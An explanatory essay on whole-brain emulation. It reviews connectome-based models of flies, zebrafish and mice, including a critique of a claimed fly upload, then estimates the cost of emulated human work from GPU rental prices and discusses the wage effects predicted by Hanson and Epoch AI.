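In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They fixed the wiring and let the other values differ between cell types. This left 734 unknown numbers: a reaction speed and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each connected pair of types. They used deep learning to adjust these numbers until the network could judge motion in video clips.

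The training used no recordings from neurons, so the researchers could test the models against 26 earlier studies of living flies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types with a known preference. They also identified T4 and T5, the cell types known to respond to movement in particular directions. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they predicted direction preferences poorly.

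This is strong evidence that a wiring map can reveal a lot about function. It supports premise 2 less well, because Lappalainen and colleagues had to know what the circuit was for before they could train a model of it. Motion detection is one of the best-understood jobs in any brain, but nobody could write down a comparable training task for most of the human cortex.

### What moved the "uploaded" fly

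In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Its chief executive soon announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The original announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reposted, credited the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and said that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that the 2024 paper contains no such figure. The figure matches the 101 out of 106 in the proboscis test and may have come from there, but that test doesn't measure how well the virtual fly imitates a real one.

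Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body. The two exchange signals every 15 ms through a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body.

| Behaviour | What the connectome model supplied | What produced the movement |
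|---|---|---|
| Walking | A speed signal from the neuron oDN1 | A controller trained to imitate walking flies |
| Turning | A steering signal from DNa01 and DNa02 | The same controller |
| Grooming | A signal to start when virtual dust reached the antennae | The body model's grooming controller |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9 after the fly touched food | The body model's feeding movement |
| Escape | Activity in escape neurons, without a body | Nothing, because Eon hadn't added it |

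Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. They also ran Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system, but described its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected behaviour. The connectome model helped determine when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but it didn't compute the movements of its six legs.

A real fly does that with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk.

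In a related test, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, which shows that lifelike walking isn't evidence of a lifelike brain. The comparison with Eon isn't exact, because Eon says its engineers set the link between brain and body by hand and only the walking controller was trained.

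Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the study of the visual system, told The Transmitter that a random network might work as well in Eon's fly, and that nobody could tell because the company hadn't published the details. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model". No peer-reviewed paper about the demonstration had appeared by mid-October 2026, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука.

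### Adding the nerve cord

Newer maps include the nerve cord, so researchers can simulate a fly's whole central nervous system in a virtual body. Minnick and colleagues did this with the map of a female fly and kept every value from the 2024 brain model. Their simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources across nine arenas with walls, while one with shuffled wiring reached 18%.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this experiment and traced the navigation to a rule the original researchers wrote by hand. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the body accordingly. The network contributes one number, the valence, which determines whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour and how strongly.

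| Odour sources reached, out of 32 | Intact wiring | Shuffled wiring | Smell-learning centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Rebuilt version | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt, with the valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly reached only 1.9 sources with the odour rule off, no more than a fly walking at random. The wiring made almost no difference when the rule was on and the valence was fixed. Minnick and colleagues had found something similar when they fixed the valence, and they acknowledged that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turns. Their shuffled fly failed because shuffling the wiring reduced the valence from 1.41 to 0.11. Producing the right valence is an achievement for an untrained network, but a much smaller one than navigation.

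Muñoz Arias also tested what the wiring can do with fewer additions, using one female and one male map. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar. When a leg joint was pushed, the wiring produced a reflex that resisted the push, and the reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests that changed the simulated muscles and motors. But neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air without an engineered controller. Leg circuits produced a walking-like rhythm only when Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with units that represent smooth firing rates.

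The two maps sometimes produced different results. A dark disc growing in the fly's view triggered the take-off signal in 16 out of 16 runs with the male map, and never with the female one. Part of the female's visual system is missing from the data, so the animals themselves probably don't differ in this way. Muñoz Arias also had to lower the strength per synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 mV for the male, so even the model's only free parameter didn't carry over from one fly to the other.

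Some successes did not depend on every detail of the wiring. MN9 still responded to sugar after Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but it stopped responding when the shuffling crossed types. The test therefore supports the general brain plan that most flies share. An emulation of a particular fly would also need the connections specific to that fly.

Minnick and colleagues found clearer gaps when they tested 15 pathways of known function with the body disconnected. Seven met every criterion the team had written down in advance. Others failed for reasons the team could trace. For example, the neuron that triggers a fast escape drives the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which the map omits. The pathway worked once the team added a substitute for these junctions by hand.

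The model's sense of smell went wrong in a different way. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, the neurons that help the fly learn about smells. In the model, it activated 68%, and once the network had started, most stayed active without an odour. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength brought the activity close to the normal range. The team knew to do this only because other researchers had recorded from real Kenyon cells.

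### Predicting a zebrafish without its wiring

Because a larval zebrafish is small and transparent, researchers can record about 80% of its brain at once and then map the same animal's wiring. ZAPBench, released in 2025 by Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues, tests how well a model predicts such recordings. The team recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli. They used a glowing protein to measure each neuron's activity roughly once a second.

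A competing model sees either the last 4 or the last 256 snapshots of activity and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute. For each step *h* into the future, the score is the average size of the error over all *N* neurons:

error(*h*) = (1/*N*) Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

Lower is better. The organisers also kept one type of stimulus out of the training data to test whether a model works in a new situation.

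The best of the first models beat simple guesses such as a neuron's average activity. One of the strongest treated the recording as a three-dimensional video, which let it use the cells' positions. In September 2025, Aygün and colleagues at Google reported a model with a lower average error than the earlier entries, including the video model. It was found by an AI system that writes and improves its own programs.

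None of these models used the fish's connectome, which people were still proofreading. They are simulations, so a good score is little evidence about emulation so far. Once the connectome is finished, researchers can run a more useful experiment by comparing the same model with and without the wiring. Even then, one snapshot a second is far too slow to show individual spikes.

The evidence that wiring helps is already better for a smaller part of the fish's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model built from the wiring of a circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model accurately predicted how the circuit's activity changes over time.

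### Reading strength from a mouse synapse

Mammals are harder to emulate because nobody can record most of their neurons. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million cells, or roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep coverage low for the foreseeable future. Anyone who emulates a mouse will have to use the structure of most of its neurons to infer how they behave.

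For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, measured how strongly one cell affected the other, and then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was roughly linear. Software could therefore estimate a synapse's strength from its size, which should be better than giving every synapse the same strength, as the fly model does.

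The experiment covered a small number of connections between excitatory cells of one kind. Knowing a synapse's size also isn't enough to predict how it changes during a burst of spikes, which most of the variables in the Tsodyks–Markram model describe. The team estimated that a synapse has, on average, at least 2.7 sites where it can release neurotransmitter, so a single number oversimplifies it.

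The MICrONS project connected structure and function on a much larger scale. Before mapping its cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the team recorded about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how often their branches pass close to each other. But this is only a tendency, so a modeller can't use it to determine how a particular neuron will respond.

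Another MICrONS group trained a network on recordings from several mice. The network, which also didn't use the wiring map, predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of images. As with the zebrafish, researchers can now predict activity rather well without modelling what causes it, so accurate prediction alone is a poor test of an emulation.

### Many settings, one recording

Recordings often can't determine a model's missing numbers, even when the recordings are perfect. Suppose a neuron's response *r* depends on two other cells, whose activity is *a* and *c*:

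*r* = *w*A*a* + *w*C*c*

If the two cells always fire together, then *a* = *c* and *r* = (*w*A + *w*C)*a*. The recording gives the sum of the two strengths but not their individual values. Strengths of 1 and 9 fit the recording as well as 5 and 5, but the two pairs predict different responses when only the first cell fires.

This problem can be serious. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, even though their settings were very different. Lappalainen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained 50 models with identical wiring and the models reached similar scores with a variety of settings.

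Finding just one of the many settings that work would be enough for a circuit with one fixed job. An emulation also has to respond correctly in situations that its builders never recorded, where settings that gave the same results in the laboratory may give different ones.

The best remedy is to switch neurons on or off and measure how others respond. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) describes how such experiments can give reliable estimates of these effects even when researchers can't see every influence on a cell. The wiring map reduces the number of pairs to test. The 172,433 neurons in Minnick's network form about 30 billion ordered pairs, but only about 12 million are directly connected.

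Such experiments measure a neuron's influence in one state of the brain. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and many neuropeptides, change that state by altering how neurons and synapses respond. A hungry fly and a well-fed one can react differently to the same sugar, even with the same wiring. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also matter. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that when a larval zebrafish's attempts to swim keep failing, activity builds up in glial cells until the fish gives up for a while. A simulated fish with every neuron but no glia would presumably keep trying to swim. Nearly all the models described here leave glia out.

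### Brains that can't learn

Most brain models have fixed synapses, but Minnick and colleagues added one learning rule to their fly model. When an odour came with a punishment signal, the rule weakened the synapses from active Kenyon cells to the neurons that drive approach. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour, and afterwards none did.

But the flies also turned away when they had received the punishment signal without the odour. Most Kenyon cells were always active, so the rule weakened their synapses even when no odour was present. After the team reduced the overactive class of synapse, the flies turned away only if they had received the odour and the punishment together. A plausible learning rule can therefore produce the wrong behaviour if the activity it acts on is wrong. In an emulation that runs for months, errors like this could accumulate.

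It's also difficult to find the right learning rules. Because mapping destroys the tissue, researchers can't image the same synapse again a day later. They can follow neurons in a dish for longer, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. Drugs, hormones and sleep all affect how people learn and remember, which suggests that a learning rule based only on the timing of spikes would be incomplete.

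### Starting with small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring the wiring, molecules and activity of the same worm, fish or fly, then building a very detailed model to find out, rather than guess, which details matter. Researchers would then use the relationships they had learned between structure and function to fill in the missing numbers for larger brains.

They also list what they consider the minimum for a candidate emulation. The fly networks of 2026 meet only part of it:

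| Minimum for a candidate emulation | The 2026 fly networks |
|---|---|
| Complete and verified wiring | Good for chemical synapses, but few gap junctions |
| Nearly all the neurons in the body | Brain and nerve cord |
| Diverse cell types | Cells differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit |
| Full plasticity, with synapses that grow and disappear | None, apart from the one added learning rule |
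| Neurons divided into compartments | Point neurons |
| Several interacting neuromodulators | None |
| Time resolution of microseconds | Steps of 100 microseconds in Muñoz Arias's model |

Nobody knows whether an emulation needs everything in the first column. The fly results suggest that different behaviours need different amounts of detail, since point neurons are enough for a feeding reflex but so far not for walking. This is a good reason to emulate small animals first, because experimenters can add one missing mechanism at a time and repeat the same tests.

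It is uncertain how much will transfer to mammals. Animals share many of the same ion channels and signalling molecules, so general methods for estimating a cell's behaviour might carry over, but particular rules might not. In the fly models, a neuron that releases glutamate inhibits its targets, whereas in the mammalian cortex glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter. Applying the fly's rule there would reverse the effect of most cortical synapses.

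Researchers would therefore have to measure at least some rules in mammalian cells. For plasticity, they might grow neurons, stimulate them in a chosen pattern, and destroy them at a set time to read their molecular state. At about $100 each, a million measurements would cost $100 million. A hundred million would cost $10 billion, or $5 billion if the price fell to $50. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Most of the cost might be a one-time expense if people differ mainly in their wiring. But genes also affect how synapses change, so copying a particular person might require new measurements on cells with that person's genes.

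## What separates computing what a brain computes from doing a job at human cost?

If the scan succeeds and the model works, an hour of the emulated person's work would still cost roughly 60 to 300 times as much as an hour from a professional who charges $200, at late-2026 prices and even assuming fairly few chips. Such an emulation would answer an old scientific question, but it would be too expensive to threaten anyone's job.

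### Three thresholds

Forecasts about brain-scale computing tend to run together three achievements:

- Demonstration: some machine does what a brain does, at any price and any speed.
- Affordability: a government or a very large firm can pay to run at least one such machine at a useful speed.
- Cost parity: the machine does a task for no more than the human cost, which is what it costs to have a competent person do it.

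A demonstration wouldn't need to run in real time to show that emulating a brain is possible. At a hundredth of real time, an emulation would take an hour and 40 minutes to answer a question that a person could answer after a minute's thought. Neuroscientists would learn a great deal from it, but it would be too slow for any employer to want.

Being able to afford a few emulations would matter mostly for strategy. A government could have emulated specialists work on codes or weapons, and a firm could have them work on better chips. The supply of chips would keep their number small. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. Twenty tireless experts might change the outcome of a secret project, but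 they would produce too little to show up in a country's economic statistics.

Mass unemployment, collapsing wages and an economy that doubles every few months all require emulations that can work as cheaply as humans, and enough chips to run millions of them.

The older forecasts look different if we convert their computer prices to hourly costs. A computer that runs continuously for five years provides about 43,800 hours of use, so dividing its price by 43,800 gives a rough hourly cost, excluding electricity.

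| Forecast | Price of the machine | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's supercomputer (Summit, which passed his upper figure in 2018) | about $200 million | about $4,600 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's million-dollar machine | $1 million | $23 |
| Moravec's and Kurzweil's personal computer | $1,000 | 2 cents |

Bostrom was predicting when brain-scale computing would become affordable. An emulation that ran in real time on a million-dollar machine would cost far less per hour than a professional, so Sandberg and Bostrom were in effect giving dates for cost parity. Moravec and Kurzweil were predicting something thousands of times cheaper than a person. Supercomputers met Bostrom's dates, but this doesn't mean that cheap artificial workers are due, because there is a price gap of several orders of magnitude between the two.

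### The price of an emulated hour

The cost of an hour of emulated work depends on three numbers:

cost per person-hour = chips × price per chip-hour ÷ speed relative to real time

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, a typical price around the start of 2026, costs $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs in real time, an hour of the emulated person's work costs $40,000, or 200 times the professional's $200. If it runs at five times real time, it does five hours of work in each hour of rental, so an hour of work costs $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

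Rents have since gone up. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By 28 November the rental price was $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). At that price, 20,000 chips cost $59,000 an hour, so the emulation costs 295 times as much as the professional if it runs in real time, or 59 times as much if it runs at five times real time.

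The number of chips matters more than the recent change in rent. Most of the chips are needed to store the synapses, and an estimate as low as 20,000 chips depends on the program being able to discard about half of the synapses.

| H100s | Synapses kept | Cost per hour at $2.95 | Multiple of $200, real time | Multiple of $200, five times real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A minority | $29,500 | 148 | Out of reach |
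| 20,000 | About half | $59,000 | 295 | 59 |
| 40,000 | Nearly all, partly in 16-bit numbers | $118,000 | 590 | 118 |
| 68,000 | All, at full precision | $200,600 | 1,003 | 201 |

The machine with 10,000 chips can't reach five times real time because each chip has twice as many neurons to update as in the 20,000-chip machine. Even with 16-bit arithmetic, it would reach only about 4.5 times. All of these multiples assume that the emulation runs in real time or faster, which no published run of a human-sized model has achieved. At a tenth of real time, the 20,000-chip emulation would cost $590,000 per person-hour.

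The formula also leaves out sleep. A faithful copy of a brain would presumably get tired, and the chips cost as much at night as during the day. If the emulated person worked eight hours in every 24, the cost per working hour would triple. The owner could avoid this by saving a well-rested copy and restarting from it after each eight-hour shift, but the copy would then remember nothing of the previous shift's work.

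### Which price to use

The rental price of an H100 varies by measure, date and provider. In the same week of October 2026, one measure put it at $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and another at $3.53 for advertised ones, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the price was $3.28 in early September, up from $2.69 a month before. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 for chips that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price, the 20,000-chip emulation would cost about $119,000 an hour.

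Chips for an emulation would probably rent for more than the average price, because an emulation needs thousands of them in one place with very fast links between them. In December, Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reported a remark by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising significantly for large, well-connected ones. Musk has a financial interest and gave no prices, but the distinction makes sense.

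Owning the machine would be much cheaper than renting it. At the $300,000 assumed earlier for a server with eight H100s, 20,000 chips cost $750 million. Spread over five years, that is about $17,000 an hour, plus power, buildings and staff. A government that kept the machine busy might therefore pay about 100 times the professional's rate in real time, and 20 times at the higher speed.

Several firms and many governments could already afford the hardware to run a human brain emulation, if anyone had a finished one. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen describes a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips that the AI company Anthropic had leased from SpaceX, and that SpaceX was offering to new tenants at around $5 per chip-hour. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the cluster has about 7 petabytes, more than enough to store every synapse of a human brain at full precision.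 At that rate, renting the cluster for a year would cost about $2.2 billion.

### Newer chips aren't cheaper for this job

Newer chips haven't lowered the price of an emulation, as the rents of 28 November show. The table gives the cost of 1.6 petabytes of memory, the amount in 20,000 H100s.

| Chip | Memory | Rent per hour | Chips needed for 1.6 PB | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | $2.95 | 20,000 | $59,000 |
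| H200 | 141 GB | $6.88 | about 11,300 | $78,000 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $9.52 | about 8,900 | $85,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 288 GB | $10.85 | about 5,600 | $60,000 |

The B300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory and rents for 3.7 times as much, but it is only slightly faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates it at about 7.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, compared with 6.7 × 10¹³ for the H100. In an emulation running on 5,600 B300s, each chip would have to update over 15 million neurons at every step, which would limit the emulation to about 1.4 times real time, compared with 4.5 times on the H100s. At those maximum speeds, an emulated hour would cost about $43,000 on the B300s and $13,000 on the H100s.

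Links between chips have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. *H100 GPU Cloud*, a guide from the rental company io.net, reports that the H100 trains AI models roughly three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100. But the H100 moves data to and from memory only 1.7 times as fast (3.35 terabytes a second instead of 2.0) and exchanges data with neighbouring chips only 1.5 times as fast (900 gigabytes a second instead of 600).

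### How many years to parity?

Computing has long been getting cheaper. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did sums by hand, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), put average growth from 1940 to 2001 at 55% a year, which halves the cost of a calculation about every 19 months. Growth was faster in the 1980s and 1990s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* estimates a tenfold improvement every four years from the same data.

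That pace didn't last. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2023 that arithmetic per dollar had recently been doubling every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general. They found that memory per chip and memory speed doubled only about every four years.

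The time to cost parity follows from the starting ratio and the halving time:

years to parity = log₂(cost of emulation ÷ human cost) × halving time

The logarithm is the number of times the price has to halve. A ratio of 40 requires 5.3 halvings, because 2 to the power of 5.3 is about 40.

| Starting ratio | Where it comes from | Halving every 2.1 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
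| 40 | $2 a chip-hour, five times real time | 11 years | 13 | 21 |
| 200 | $2 a chip-hour, real time | 16 | 19 | 31 |
| 59 | $2.95, five times real time | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| 295 | $2.95, real time | 17 | 21 | 33 |
| 590 | $2.95, real time, 40,000 chips | 19 | 23 | 37 |

With the $2 price and Epoch AI's halving times for arithmetic, parity arrives in about 11 to 19 years, between 2037 and 2045. Using the November rent instead adds a year or two. At Nordhaus's average pace, parity would take 8 to 12 years. For work that pays $20 an hour, the price has to halve another 3.3 times, which adds seven or eight years to the dates based on Epoch AI's halving times.

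The last column is included because most of an emulation's cost is memory. Epoch AI's four-year figure is for memory per chip, not memory per dollar, so it is only a stand-in for a measured halving time for cost. But the November rents suggest it isn't too pessimistic, since three years of new chips brought no improvement in memory per dollar.

A shortage accounts for part of that. SemiAnalysis reports that demand for AI chips has driven up prices throughout the supply chain, including the prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and NAND, the memory in solid-state drives. The fast memory in AI chips is made of stacked DRAM, so anyone running an emulation would be competing for the scarcest part of the machine. Even old chips now cost more to rent. Rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher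 Overnight*. In November, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, Nvidia's finance chief said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of the H100's generation were paying up to twice the original price.

One year of rising rents doesn't overturn an eighty-year trend. Shortages tend to end when manufacturers build more factories, and rents could then fall quickly to catch up with the trend. But forecasts based on the trend alone can mislead, because it tracks what a calculation costs to produce, while a buyer pays the market price, which also depends on demand for the chips. If AI companies keep finding profitable uses for them, anyone who wants to run an emulation will have to outbid those companies.

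### What better programs could do

Halving the number of chips an emulation needs brings parity with human cost forward by the time chips take to halve in price. If programmers found a way to run the same emulation at the same speed on a quarter of the chips, parity would come four or five years sooner on the recent trend in the price of arithmetic. If software instead improved steadily, halving the number of chips every 2.5 years while the price of chips also halved every 2.5 years, the cost would halve every 15 months, and a 200-fold gap would close in under ten years.

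Programmers probably could not keep this up for long. The chip count already includes the biggest saving in arithmetic, which comes from not updating idle synapses. The state of the synapses must still be stored, and the ways of fitting it onto fewer chips either lose information or reduce the speed, which is also in the formula.

A more radical approach is distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a large one. Engineers could run the emulation, record what each region does, and train a cheap replacement for that region. Carlsmith's functional estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s suggests how much this could save. About 15 H100s can reach that rate at peak in 32-bit arithmetic, and at $2.95 an hour each they would cost $44 an hour, well under the professional's rate. If the estimate is right, nearly all of an emulation's cost comes from reproducing the brain's internal workings rather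 than performing its functions.

But nobody knows how far distillation can go. A network that imitates a person's next few seconds might be fairly easy to train. Imitating how the person's beliefs and skills change over months is much harder, because getting the training data may require running the expensive original for months. At some point the result also stops being an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, which wouldn't bother an employer but might matter to someone who had hoped to survive as an upload.

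### Electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts. Even if the chips were free, that electricity would cost $980 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about five times what the professional charges. If the emulation ran at five times real time, the electricity would cost $196 per person-hour, almost exactly the professional's rate. The rest of each server adds considerably to the cost, because Nvidia's eight-chip H100 machine draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip, before cooling.

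To match a human's cost of $200 an hour while running in real time, the 20,000 chips would have to cost 1 cent an hour each, including power. An H100's electricity alone costs about 5 cents an hour, so the chips would have to use less energy as well as cost less.

Electricity is currently under 2% of the rent, so it isn't what holds emulation back. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips doubled about every three years. At that rate, the chips' electricity would fall to $200 an hour in about seven years, well before the rent fell that far. Physics allows much lower power use, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, one 700,000th of the emulation's power. That much electricity would cost about a seventh of a cent an hour.

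### When parity is the wrong test

Some people are worth far more than the $200-an-hour professional used in the comparison so far, and an employer cannot hire a second copy of them. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, an AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, or $25,000 an hour if he worked 2,500 hours a year. At the November rent, an emulation running at five times real time would cost $11,800 per person-hour, less than half as much. For a few people, then, the hardware may already cost less than their labor.

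The comparison makes emulation look somewhat more valuable than it is. Companies pay part of such sums in shares, and they pay partly to keep a person away from competitors, which a copy wouldn't do. A tenth copy of the same researcher would be worth less than the first, because it would tend to have the same ideas. The scan destroys the brain, so the people whose copies would be worth most have the strongest reasons to refuse, though a company might find it easier to recruit someone who was already dying.

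Speed is valuable in itself when a problem needs one long chain of thought. An emulation running at five times real time could do ten years of one physicist's thinking in two years, for about $1 billion in rent. The same $59,000 an hour would hire 295 professionals, but even 295 physicists couldn't complete that chain of thought in two years. Governments have spent several times $1 billion on a single telescope or particle accelerator. The emulation's advantage shrinks if it has to wait for experiments, which its faster thinking doesn't speed up.

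Emulations could also do work that no living person can do at any wage. An experimenter could run the same mind twice from the same saved state, change one thing in the second run, and compare the results. A family or a university might pay to consult an emulation of someone who had died. An intelligence agency might want an analyst with no contact with the outside world, though keeping one would be ethically appalling.

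This is a good argument against treating the parity date as the moment when emulation begins to matter, because a state that cared enough about one problem would not wait until 2040 for the price to fall. But these uses involve only dozens or hundreds of emulations, and they depend on scarcity. They don't lead to an economy in which machines do most of the work, and the ordinary worker's wage remains the right comparison for that.

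### Hanson's wage argument

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* how emulations would change the economy. His main point was that they would be cheap to reproduce. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, but a trained emulation can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run the copy. Hanson expected emulations to multiply quickly, as long as each additional one could cover its own cost. He expected wages to fall as a result, while total wealth rose.

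Hanson later stated where wages would stop falling, in an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*. Competition would push the pay in any occupation down until it covered only the computer an emulation runs on, that copy's share of the training bill, and just enough extra to attract a second good candidate. Per hour of work, that is roughly:

wage = hardware and running cost ÷ speed + training cost ÷ (copies × hours each copy works) + premium

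Copying reduces the middle term, the cost of training per hour of work. Suppose an emulation running at five times real time needs 10,000 hours to learn a profession. At $11,800 an hour, the training costs $118 million. If only one copy then works for 10,000 hours, training adds $11,800 to the cost of each hour, doubling it. If a thousand copies each work that long, training adds only $11.80 an hour. This requires an emulation that can learn, which most present brain models can't do.

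Emulations start to affect human wages when this total falls below what people earn, beginning with the best-paid jobs. At the November rent, $11,800 an hour for 2,000 hours a year is about $24 million, so copies would at most hold down the pay of a few executives and star researchers. To compete with the $200-an-hour professional, an emulation at five times real time has to run on chips that rent for 5 cents an hour, 1/59 of the November price. For a $20-an-hour job, the chips have to rent for half a cent an hour.

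The machines must be plentiful as well as cheap, since Hanson's condition is that manufacturers can make "lots of em computers fast" ("em" is his word for an emulation). Replacing a million workers with emulations running at five times real time would take 200,000 machines of 20,000 chips each, or 4 billion H100s. That is a hundred times as many as are forecast to exist at the end of 2026. Until supply catches up, an emulation's owner could charge about what a human charges and keep the difference. Human wages would begin to fall only as more machines arrived.

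Wages might also rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models an economy in which machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. At this stage, better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise with computer productivity. Once machines can do most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh the effect of making their work more valuable, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every 2.5 years, wages fall by about 24% a year.

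Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about any machine that can replace people in every kind of work, whether or not it copies a brain. If artificial workers multiply faster than land, raw materials and other inputs that are hard to increase, each additional worker has less to work with and adds less output, so wages fall. But these workers would also invent better technology, which raises what an hour of work can produce. It is an open question which effect would be larger, and the answer depends on how hard the scarce inputs are to replace.

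In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on an economy of emulations, Hanson reasons that emulations would behave much as people do because they are copies of people. A reviewer on Econlib, an economics website, objects that on Hanson's own account employers would copy only a tiny group of people. The reviewer expects them to pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so most of what we know about ordinary people wouldn't apply to the emulations. This objection is persuasive, but it strengthens the wage argument, since such workers would accept a smaller premium over the cost of their hardware.

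## Does the cost of a useful task fall as fast as the cost of raw computing?

An emulation gets cheaper only as fast as chips, memory and simulation software improve, because the brain it copies largely fixes how much computation it needs. A language model doesn't have to copy a brain, so a newer one can often reach the same answer with far fewer operations. The cost of a given score on a written test has therefore fallen much faster than the price of computing. It's less clear whether the cost of useful work has fallen as fast, because that cost also includes failed attempts and checking, and nobody has published a good record of the total over time.

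### Four prices that move differently

When people say that AI is getting cheaper, or more expensive, they may mean any of four prices.

| Price | What stays the same from year to year | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Price per operation | One arithmetic step | Long-run halving every two to three years, though chip rents rose in 2026 |
| Price per token | One token from the same model | Almost flat |
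| Price of a fixed ability | A score on a particular test | Roughly 5 to 13 times cheaper each year |
| Cost of the hardest task then possible | Only that the best available model does it | Perhaps 3 to 18 times more expensive each year |

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge by the token. Two relationships connect the prices:

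price per token = operations per token × price per operation × seller's markup

cost of one attempt = tokens used × price per token

Cheaper operations lower the cost of an attempt if everything else stays the same, but it rarely does. A larger model uses more operations per token, and a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, uses more tokens.

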